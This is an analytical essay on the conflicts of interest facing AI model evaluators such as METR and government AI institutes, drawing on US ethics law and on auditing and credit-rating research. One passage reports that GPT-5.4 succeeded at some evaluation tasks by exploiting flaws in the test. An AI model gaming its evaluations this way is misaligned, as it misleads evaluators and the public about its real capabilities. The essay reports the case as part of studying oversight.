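Much of the case for charging labs fees is that an evaluator that refuses lab money usually needs donors, and may depend on one of them more than it would on any customer. Of the roughly $50 million in large donations whose amounts Epoch discloses, about $48 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Losing Coefficient Giving would hurt Epoch far more than losing OpenAI or Google as a client.

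Fees also bring in money when a lab needs work done, without a fundraising campaign, so an evaluator can hire and keep permanent staff. It seems fair, too, that labs should pay to examine the risks they create. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid accidentally subsidising its partners, and it spends the profits mainly on free public research.

An evaluator that labs pay risks losing their business. After Meta bought a stake in Scale, OpenAI's finance chief said publicly that OpenAI intended to keep working with it. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing the work out (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Google reportedly planned to leave as well. OpenAI said it had already been winding the work down because it needed more specialised data, and no one suggests that it was punishing Scale for a harsh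 test. But labs can evidently drop a supplier quickly, without giving a reason that outsiders can check.

An unhappy lab can withhold access from METR, but it can withhold both access and income from an evaluator it pays. Suppose an evaluator has an annual budget of $10 million and four lab clients that each pay $2.5 million. If one leaves after a critical report, the evaluator must replace a quarter of its income or dismiss staff, and there are few other labs to sell to. Apollo and SecureBio refuse fees that depend on outcomes, but this doesn't stop a client from leaving over a critical report.

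The market can favour lenient evaluators even if all of them are honest. Suppose three evaluators test the same model, and one finds two serious problems, another finds five, and the most thorough finds nine. If labs keep hiring the one that found two, it will grow and train the next generation of evaluators, while the most thorough one shrinks. A rule against misrepresenting results would not prevent this, because all three reported their findings accurately.

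Labs have reasons to hire tough evaluators. A company would rather learn about a security flaw from a contractor than from an attacker, and an evaluator known for leniency gives a lab little credibility. These reasons are strongest when the results stay private and the flaws are easy to fix, and weaker when the evaluator will publish its conclusions and fixing the problem means delaying a release that competitors are racing to match.

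An evaluator that charges fees can limit its dependence on any one lab by capping the share of income from a single client, signing multi-year contracts that require payment whatever it finds, and announcing when a client leaves. SecureBio's mixture of paid and unpaid work probably helps too, as long as the unpaid part has reliable funding. But even a 20% cap would require at least five paying clients of similar size. Few labs build frontier models, so much of the remaining income would have to come from governments, other businesses or donors. More radically, labs could pay into a common fund and have somebody else choose the evaluator, an arrangement that researchers have tested with auditors in another industry.

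## Government evaluators and the law on divestment

Taxpayers fund government evaluators, which therefore need neither fees from labs nor donations from people who own lab shares. In the US, their staff are also subject to a criminal law on conflicts of interest and can go to prison for breaking it. METR, Apollo and Epoch write their own rules, and employees who break them mainly risk losing their jobs.

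### What American officials may not do

The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), known as section 208, makes it a crime for an official to take part personally and substantially in a particular government matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. Taking part includes giving advice, making a recommendation and investigating, so the ban can cover a researcher who tests a model as well as the director who approves the report.

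The official must also stay out of the matter if the interest belongs to her spouse, her minor child, a business partner, an organisation where she is a director or employee, or a company with which she is negotiating a job. This rule would have applied to two people connected with METR if they had worked at a federal agency. Without a waiver, Holden Karnofsky could not have advised on a review of Anthropic while he had an interest in the company through his wife, and the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic could not have worked on its assessment.

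Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), a particular matter has to focus on specific parties or a distinct, identifiable group. A rule that covers only meat-packing plants counts, but a safety rule for every employer in the country doesn't. Testing one lab's model would therefore count, and writing a standard that only a handful of frontier labs have to meet probably would too.

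The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the official's interest, though the amount of money at stake is irrelevant. Because of this condition, section 208 might not apply to evaluators with little power over labs. If an agency licensed models, refusing a license would plainly cost the lab money. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has no power to block a release, so a lawyer could argue that its test results affect a lab's value only if other people choose to act on them. A separate rule partly fills this gap by requiring officials to consider whether a reasonable person would question their impartiality, which is close to METR's own test.

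An official with a conflict can usually keep her shares and recuse herself. Recusal is harder for the head of an agency, because actively supervising a subordinate's work counts as taking part in it.

The person who appointed the official can also waive the ban if he decides that her interest is too small to be likely to affect her work. The waiver must be in writing and issued before she acts, and the public can request a copy. He may consider how much the holding is worth compared with her other assets, how much discretion she has, and how badly the agency needs her, but he may not rely on statements about her good character. METR's staff judge their colleagues' conflicts, and a similar rule would stop them from relying on their trust in each other. The rule's weak point is that an agency short of AI experts could cite its need for their services to excuse nearly anyone.

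### Why private lab shares are hard to exempt

Officials don't need a waiver for holdings that the regulations treat as too remote or too small to matter. The 2009 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations gives these limits, which for shares include anything owned by a spouse or minor child:

| Holding | Most an official can own and still take part |
|---|---|
| Diversified mutual fund | No limit |
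| Funds that concentrate on the affected industry | $50,000 |
| Publicly traded shares in companies affected by a matter with specific parties | $15,000 |
| Publicly traded shares, where the companies are affected but are not parties | $25,000 |
| Publicly traded shares, for a general rule affecting an industry | $25,000 in one company, $50,000 in all |
| Shares in a private company | No exemption |

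The first row is a sensible way to handle index funds, which almost everyone with a pension owns. The fourth covers competitors, which Apollo's published rule on staff interests omits. In an example from the regulations, an adviser reviewing a new cancer drug owns $20,000 of shares in the company that makes the only competing drug. He may take part, but he would need a waiver if he owned $30,000.

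The small-holding exemptions don't cover OpenAI shares, because they aren't publicly traded. An official with $1,000 of them would need a waiver to work on a matter that directly affected OpenAI's value, while a colleague with $10,000 of shares in a publicly traded lab could rely on the exemption. xAI announced in February that it would merge with SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), and the June newsletter of Cravath (2026), a law firm, reports SpaceX's first day of public trading.

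A listing helps only people with small holdings. The average Anthropic employee's reported stake of $44 million is nearly 3,000 times the $15,000 limit. The regulations' definition of securities includes common and preferred stock but not options, so an official who still held options in a listed lab would probably need a waiver too. A holding can also rise above the limit during an evaluation. If an official's Anthropic shares were worth $14,000 when she began, a rise of just over 7% would force her to stop, sell the excess or seek a waiver.

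Section 208 bans officials from acting on a conflict of interest, but not from owning the asset that creates it. An agency can order an official to sell a holding that seriously conflicts with her duties. It can also ban certain holdings outright, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, does with bank shares for some of its staff. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that several of the policy and evaluation jobs under discussion required people to give up or donate lab equity.

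An official required to divest OpenAI shares might have to wait for the next tender offer to sell them. Until then, she would have to stay away from OpenAI's models and probably from its rivals' models too, so she could do very little evaluation work.

Financial disclosure lets outsiders follow some of these sales. Emil Michael, who oversees AI at the US defence department and is not an evaluator, made up to $24 million in profit selling a private stake in xAI, according to ethics records reported in *US defense official overseeing AI reaped millions selling xAI stock*. He sold after the department had made an agreement with the company. Whether he broke section 208 depends on whether he took part in a matter affecting xAI while he held the stake, and on whether he had a waiver, so the timing alone doesn't prove a violation.

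### Tax relief on a required sale

Early lab employees may have paid almost nothing for their shares, so nearly the whole sale price is taxable gain. Federal officials can postpone this tax with a certificate of divestiture, a written decision that they need to sell to comply with conflict-of-interest rules. They must get the certificate before they sell. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, its aims include attracting and keeping highly qualified people.

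Under the U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, the official has 60 days from the sale to put the money into permitted investments, such as government bonds or diversified funds. She then pays tax on her gains only up to the amount she didn't reinvest, and pays tax on the remaining gains when she sells the new investments.

Suppose three people each sell shares for $2 million that originally cost them $100,000, and the tax rate on gains is 20%.

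| Seller | Gain taxed now | Tax due now |
|---|---|---|
| Official with a certificate who reinvests $2 million | $0 | $0 |
| Official with a certificate who reinvests $1.5 million | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Employee of a nonprofit evaluator | $1.9 million | $380,000 |

The relief covers employees of the executive branch, judges, and their spouses and dependent children. Staff at private evaluators have no equivalent, however strict their employer's rules are. METR's founder therefore could not have used a certificate when she sold her OpenAI equity. The relief also excludes "special government employees", who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year, so an expert who advises an agency part-time may have to give up lab shares on worse terms than a full-time official.

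Congress could extend the relief to nonprofit evaluators, though it would first have to decide which organisations qualify. Even without the relief, the tax is a poor reason to keep the shares, because the nonprofit employee in this example still has $1.62 million after paying it.

Certificates also leave a public trace, because the Office of Government Ethics lists them by the official's name.

### The rules at the UK's AI Security Institute

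The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its staff are civil servants. The Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare any shares they or their immediate family hold if they could use their official position to increase the shares' value. They must then follow the department's instructions on whether to keep, sell or otherwise manage the shares. Separate rules on outside appointments can require departing officials to get approval before taking a job in business.

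These rules are more flexible than section 208. They set no fixed limit below which a holding is safe, and a department can decide case by case how to deal with shares in a private company. But the public has to trust the department, which doesn't normally publish the declarations of ordinary staff.

Outsiders therefore learn most from what officials choose to disclose. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's research director in 2024, replied to aysja's post that he had left OpenAI before any equity vested and had never owned any. He also mentioned an ordinary, time-limited agreement with Alphabet, Google's parent company, not to recruit its staff. If we take his word for it, he had no OpenAI shares, but he didn't mention Alphabet shares. Those would at least be easy to sell, because Alphabet is a public company.

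### American officials who came from labs

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its alignment research, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. When he joined the government in 2024, he left a body that oversees Anthropic, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). According to the same report, he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were close and once lived together. Section 208 covers trustees and directors but not friendships, which only the broader rule on impartiality might cover.

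In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. He remained a senior technical adviser to the government. The foundation announced that he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. It did not say whether he had ever owned OpenAI shares.

Under section 208, though, the foundation's stake disqualifies him as if it were his own, because he sits on its board. The regulations exempt some investments held by charities, but only if the securities are publicly traded or issued by governments and the charity is merely an investor. The exemption doesn't apply here because OpenAI is private and the foundation controls it. His recusal also rightly covers every model evaluation, since a bad result for Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI. But it means the government can't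 use one of its most experienced evaluators to evaluate models.

The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed institute. In April, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department had replaced Burns with Chris Fall, a former energy official, before Burns had finished joining. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.

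Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, so the objection may have had more to do with politics than with bias in testing. Mitchell doesn't mention any shares. If Burns owned some, the government could have ordered him to sell them or kept him away from Anthropic's models, but neither would have changed where he used to work.

### Voluntary access and political pressure

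Government evaluators in both countries have relied on labs to give them access voluntarily, so they share METR's access problem. President Biden's administration obtained voluntary promises from leading companies to share details of their models. In September 2026 President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary agreement, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. His administration hasn't explained how it will check what the companies do.

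A government evaluator also has to please politicians. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the American centre to report to it informally. The centre had no permanent head because Fall had resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). It had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Critics fear officials could tone down its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

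Earlier, the Commerce Department had removed the details of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Like a lab with a veto, a government evaluator's superiors can withhold results, and they can change their minds about publication after the tests are done. METR at least negotiates the right to publish in advance.

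Public funding does little to protect an evaluator's independence when the budget is small. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That is probably good for safety, but an evaluator whose budget depends partly on a lab's lobbying has another reason to stay on good terms with that lab.

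### Moving from government to a lab

Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving the government in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Section 208 applies as soon as an official starts negotiating for a job with a lab, but not while the official only hopes for an offer. An evaluator who wants a job at a lab could therefore avoid criticising it for years without triggering Section 208, as long as job talks begin after the evaluator's last report.

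Other federal rules restrict what officials do after they leave government. Former officials can never represent a new employer before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part, and senior officials face a one-year ban on representing anyone before their old agency. These rules limit lobbying by former insiders, but they don't generally stop an evaluator from joining a lab whose models she has tested, so they do little to reduce the incentive to favor a lab in the hope of a job there. A waiting period before evaluators could work for labs they had recently tested would reduce that incentive, though it would make it harder to recruit people who could earn far more elsewhere.

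### Government evaluators inside labs

Some proposals in Congress in 2026 would place government evaluators inside labs. This would give the government better access than short pre-release tests, provided labs had a legal duty to admit the evaluators. A more modest bill, from Representative Jay Obernolte, would establish the American centre in law. The House science committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but wouldn't by itself require labs to give it any access.

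If embedded evaluators were federal employees, section 208 would automatically bar them from assessing a lab while they held more than a trivial amount of its shares or were discussing a job there, unless they had a waiver. But the government might hire contractors instead, because they already have the skills, and section 208 doesn't generally cover a contractor's staff. Congress would then need to write equivalent rules into the law or require them in every contract.

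Working inside a lab would also strengthen pressures that section 208 barely addresses. An embedded evaluator would eat lunch with the people she was judging, see how much they earned, and perhaps get informal hints about a job long before any negotiation. The government could move evaluators between labs every year or two and have a second team that never works on site review their conclusions. Rotation would sacrifice some expertise, because each evaluator would have to learn a new lab's systems, but she would have less time to become a colleague of the staff.

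## Evidence from financial and pollution auditing

In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must step aside after five years and can't return to that role for another five. Embedded AI evaluators might rotate in roughly the same way. Accountants have had much longer than AI evaluators to work out independence rules, and researchers have run experiments on auditors in other industries. But the law requires listed companies to be audited, while a lab can usually release a model without letting an outsider test it.

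### Independence rules for company auditors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, decides when a company's auditor counts as independent. A firm fails the test in Rule 2-01 of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the firm unable to judge its client impartially. METR uses a similar test for conflicts but applies it to itself. In 2020 the SEC quoted a Supreme Court opinion that accurate accounts are not enough, since "the public must also perceive them as being accurate".

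Some relationships automatically disqualify an audit firm. Any direct investment in the client does, however small, whether in shares or options. An indirect investment does if it is material, meaning large enough to matter, but an ordinary holding in a diversified fund is allowed. The ban covers investments held by the audit team, everyone who supervises them up to the firm's chief executive, and the other partners in the lead partner's office, along with all their spouses and dependants.

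If METR had been an accounting firm, Barnes's OpenAI equity would have disqualified the whole organisation from auditing OpenAI until she sold her stake. Recusing herself would not have solved the problem, because a chief executive is always in the chain of command.

A new auditor's staff must sell their shares in the client before the firm signs the contract or starts work, whichever comes first. Someone who inherits shares in a client has up to 30 days to sell them after she knows about them and has the right to sell. Waiting until the holder has the right to sell before counting the days would suit lab shares, which holders often can't sell between tender offers. But the exception doesn't cover shares an auditor earned in a previous job, so a former OpenAI employee would have to stay off the audit until OpenAI let her sell.

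The rule also bars an accounting firm from auditing a client that has invested directly in the firm. Under it, Scale could not audit Meta, and Goodfire could not audit Anthropic. However, the rule's specific bans on investments don't cover a client's competitors. Section 208 is a better model here because it can also cover a stake in a rival.

Audit rules also limit moves between accounting firms and their clients. If a member of the audit team takes a senior financial post at the client, the firm generally loses its independence unless she has been off the audit for about a year. A former employee of the client can join the accounting firm, but can't help audit any period when she worked at the client. An AI version of the second rule would have to specify which models a former lab employee may evaluate, since a lab may start work on a model long before releasing it.

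The largest accounting firms must also require staff to promptly report job talks with a client, remove those staff from the audit at once, and review the work they have already done. Under these rules, METR would have had to replace the evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic and review that person's earlier work, which is harder for a small organisation than for a firm with thousands of staff.

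Free tokens have no close equivalent in accounting. The SEC bans direct business relationships between auditors and clients, but lets auditors buy a client's products as ordinary consumers. An evaluator that paid the normal price for tokens would fit that exception better than one that accepted them free. SEC staff also warn, in *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, that an auditor whose client owes it large overdue fees may appear to have a direct interest in the client's results.

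The SEC revised its rules on auditors' investments in 2000, before the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed after an accounting scandal. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act severely restricted the other services auditors can sell to their clients, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. It also raised the criminal penalties for accounting fraud and created a nonprofit board that decides who may audit listed companies and investigates and fines auditors.

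The restrictions on other services exist partly to stop auditors from checking their own work. An AI evaluator has the same problem if it helps a lab write a safety policy and later judges whether the policy is adequate, even if it does both for free.

Another part of the Act requires auditors of many companies to vouch separately for the company's assessment of its financial controls. The SEC has proposed keeping this requirement only for the largest category of companies (Ho, *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that the change would exempt about 80% of listed companies, though all would still need an audit of their accounts. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denied in June that the agency was trying to weaken auditor independence (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

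Through all these changes, the client still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out of Sarbanes-Oxley.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that they knew of no audit market in which someone other than the audited party hires the auditor. They created one with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

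In 1996 a court began requiring many of Gujarat's more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that cheated. Even so, many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements, since plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

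The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of the plants for a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
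- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked plants under the old system without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. These auditors often reported figures between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention.

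| Share of readings | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Just below the limit for airborne particles, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Just below the limit for airborne particles, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and those firms reported more pollution at the plants where the reform applied. The result therefore isn't explained by better auditors being more likely to sign up for the reformed system.

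About six months after the last audits, plants under the reformed system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the difference came from cleaner water, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system inflated the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the highest readings are capped.

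The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the regulator threatened the plant with closure or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases. It did so in less than 10% of cases when pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

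Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because every reformed plant got every part and there were too few plants to test the parts separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. Auditors paid a higher fee could still invent readings if nobody checked them, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if plants could choose their auditors.

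Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which hints that the bonus had an effect. But every auditor in the reformed system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused the jump. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the people doing the backchecks might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

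The firms that worked under both systems show that the same firm can report more or less honestly depending on who hires it and who checks it. An AI evaluator's incentives therefore matter even if it has a good reputation. AI evaluators probably don't invent results as these auditors did, since their reports get far more public attention. But they make many more judgement calls, so they can be lenient without lying.

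Backchecks are probably the easiest part to copy. A second team could repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same saved version of a model, which, unlike a factory's emissions, doesn't change from week to week. But the lab would have to give the second team access, and no instrument can check a conclusion such as "the risk is low".

Random assignment would be harder in AI because few organisations can test frontier models well, and each needs time to learn how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need this kind of time to get started. A central pool of funding would help evaluators that charge labs, but it wouldn't stop a lab from denying them access. Even in Gujarat, where plants risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity if they filed no audit, only about 70% filed one in each year.

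### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit ratings provide a cleaner test of how the payer affects an evaluator's judgment, because only the payer changed. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The big agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974, according to *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). For those four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

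Jiang and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's were lower while investors were paying S&P. After S&P switched to charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest, either because S&P could expect a higher fee or because the bond was of lower quality. The comparison with Moody's helps rule out a general change in the economy as the cause. But S&P switched only once, so some other change at the agency that year could have contributed.

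Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to those paid by investors. This may be because companies tell more to an agency they have hired. If so, being paid by issuers may have made agencies more lenient but also better informed, and the net effect on investors is hard to judge.

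Having investors pay for credit ratings, instead of the companies being rated, doesn't guarantee neutrality either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of the investor who was paying. They leaned less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors to scrutinise the rating. This suggests that a donor who wants alarming findings could bias an AI evaluator, as could a lab that wants reassuring ones, and that expert readers would help in both cases.

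The bond study supports METR's refusal of fees, especially for work on the largest labs and on models whose safety is in doubt. It is much weaker evidence about access, because the rating agencies were competing for fees.

### Bias without intent

An evaluator may lean towards a lab without meaning to. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for the second, even though nobody's pay depended on the answer.

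The difference is modest, but the auditors had reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

A second experiment tested whether people could drop their bias when they were paid to be accurate. Moore and colleagues put 112 volunteers into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. The advisers first helped their clients prepare to negotiate over a company. They then privately gave the researchers their own valuation, and earned an extra $3 if it was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. On average, the sellers' advisers said $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers said $9.8 million.

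The advisers knew their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. Those working for buyers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the experts'. Lab employees who don't notice their shares affecting their judgement may be making a similar mistake.

The researchers also varied how the advisers were paid. Some got a fixed fee, some got more if their client did well in the negotiation, and some hoped for a reward the client could choose to give afterwards. This made no significant difference to their private valuations. In a third experiment, every adviser got a fixed fee, and some chatted with their clients first while others never met them. The advisers were again biased, and whether they had met their clients made no significant difference.

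The experiment shows that removing the financial incentive may not remove the bias, but it doesn't show that equity is harmless. The advisers stood to gain a few dollars, not millions. With only about nine advisers for each combination of role and payment, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

The results apply most directly to an evaluator that a lab hires to help make its safety case, and less to METR, which doesn't take a lab's side before judging it. But METR staff who work in Anthropic's offices could come to see a problem as Anthropic's staff see it, even if they own no shares and receive no fee. Real evaluators also have reputations to protect, while the volunteers faced no punishment for being wrong. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts can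 compromise professionals who are often unaware of it. If this is right, threatening evaluators with penalties for dishonesty would do little to reduce this kind of bias, because they would believe they were being honest.

### How disclosure can backfire

Nearly all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the adviser's conflict. Disclosure can also lead advisers to exaggerate more, partly because they feel entitled to after giving fair warning and partly to offset the discount they expect.

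Suppose a house is worth $500,000, and an adviser who profits from a high price estimates its value at $550,000. After disclosing her interest, she raises her estimate to $650,000. If her client subtracts $50,000 to allow for the conflict, his figure of $600,000 is twice as far from the true value as her first estimate.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both of these motives in further experiments and again found that they can make advice more biased. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers who had reputations to consider and who told clients how much money was in jars of coins. They also conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and add that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

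Other experiments have found that disclosure does less damage when advisers face feedback, sanctions or professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020) are sceptical of the most favourable results, arguing in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Readers of AI evaluations rarely have such a clear sign of deliberate deception.

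AI evaluators probably have less room for deliberate exaggeration than these advisers did, because they publish their methods and critics such as Bak-Coleman and Gyges check their disclosures for problems. A more realistic danger is that, after disclosing its free tokens, an evaluator may feel it has given fair warning and see less need to start paying for them. Disclosures about missing evidence, such as METR's about Anthropic's redactions, are more useful because they show readers which conclusions they can't check.

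Competition is also unlikely to protect readers of AI evaluations in the way it may protect the clients in Deck and Tracy's market. Those clients needed accurate advice and chose their own advisers, whereas labs choose the AI evaluators.

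## Independence standards proposed for AI auditors

Labs still choose most of their outside evaluators, so evaluators have written independence rules for themselves. The best known is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, whose checklist METR filled in for its November assessment of Anthropic. Beth Barnes and Chris Painter of METR and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI co-wrote it with others, so some of the people it binds helped decide how strict it would be. Its title calls the rules "minimum operating conditions". SecureBio, which also helped develop the standard, sorts the requirements under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, freedom of analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

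Brundage and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AEF-1, propose stricter rules for full audits. OpenAI has published its own terms and advice for outside testers.

### Who may own shares

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* says that under AEF-1, people should not help evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in it. If this rule had applied in 2022, it would have excluded METR's founder from any evaluation of OpenAI, because she held shares in the company that she could not yet sell.

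The rule as described there doesn't cover shares in a competitor, so someone in Jacob Coxon's position could evaluate Anthropic while owning part of OpenAI. AEF-1's checklist already includes a question about whether staff work for the lab's direct competitors, and AEF-1 could easily extend it to shares. Because the rule covers only direct stakes, it also leaves out those held through other companies. That makes sense for index funds, but an evaluator with most of her savings in Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, could still evaluate Anthropic.

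Brundage and colleagues are stricter than AEF-1 on most subjects but more lenient on individual auditors' equity. They write that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in a company they assess, but in a note they bar only lead auditors from holding direct equity and let everyone else on the audit keep their shares if they disclose them. They explain that many experts on frontier AI own lab equity, and excluding all of them could leave too few auditors.

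This exception is risky because junior staff also make decisions that change results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR estimated the length of task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the test, and the estimate fell to about six hours once METR stopped counting those successes. A reviewer who owned shares in the lab would have had a financial stake in how such cases were classified, even if somebody else signed the report.

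OpenAI's playbook has no rule on equity. Neither does OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which sets out the terms the company offers evaluators.

### Who pays the evaluator

AEF-1, Brundage and colleagues, and OpenAI all rule out payment that depends on the results. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

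OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, and some decline it. The company counts both direct payment and free or subsidised use of its models as compensation, so by its definition the free tokens it gives METR are compensation.

Brundage and colleagues also propose barring audit firms from depending on any one client for a material share of their revenue. Accounting standards typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An AI auditor would need at least ten clients paying equal fees to stay within a 10% limit, or seven to stay within 15%. There aren't that many leading labs, so Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit or having auditors do more work for other kinds of companies.

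They also want strict boundaries between audits and other services, such as consulting, a rule that makes that income harder to find. An evaluator that follows both rules has to look for customers outside the small group of labs it knows best.

They also propose stronger independence requirements for audits that offer more assurance. The four levels differ in length and cost as well:

- Level 1 takes a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors make ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures.
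- Level 2 takes months and costs $1 million or more. It adds waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, a wider spread of clients, and public terms of engagement.
- Level 3 lasts for years and could cost several million dollars annually. Somebody other than the audited company must pay, and an oversight body sees the unredacted reports.
- Level 4 uses several independently selected teams with full access to the company, and probably needs government involvement.

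The authors call the cost figures very uncertain, and they don't consider the top two levels feasible yet.

It seems reasonable to put more effort into independence when people will rely more heavily on the result. But level 1 auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust, so a friendly auditor can be lenient by asking fewer questions. A ban on direct equity would be a small burden even at that level.

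Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to audited companies paying their auditors. In November, *Key Institutional Considerations* still described a market in which labs choose and pay for their own evaluations.

### Access when a lab refuses

An evaluator can meet every financial rule and still depend on the lab for evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends agreeing on access in advance, with a process for requesting more if the evaluator finds something unexpected. It warns that a lab with too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the assessment.

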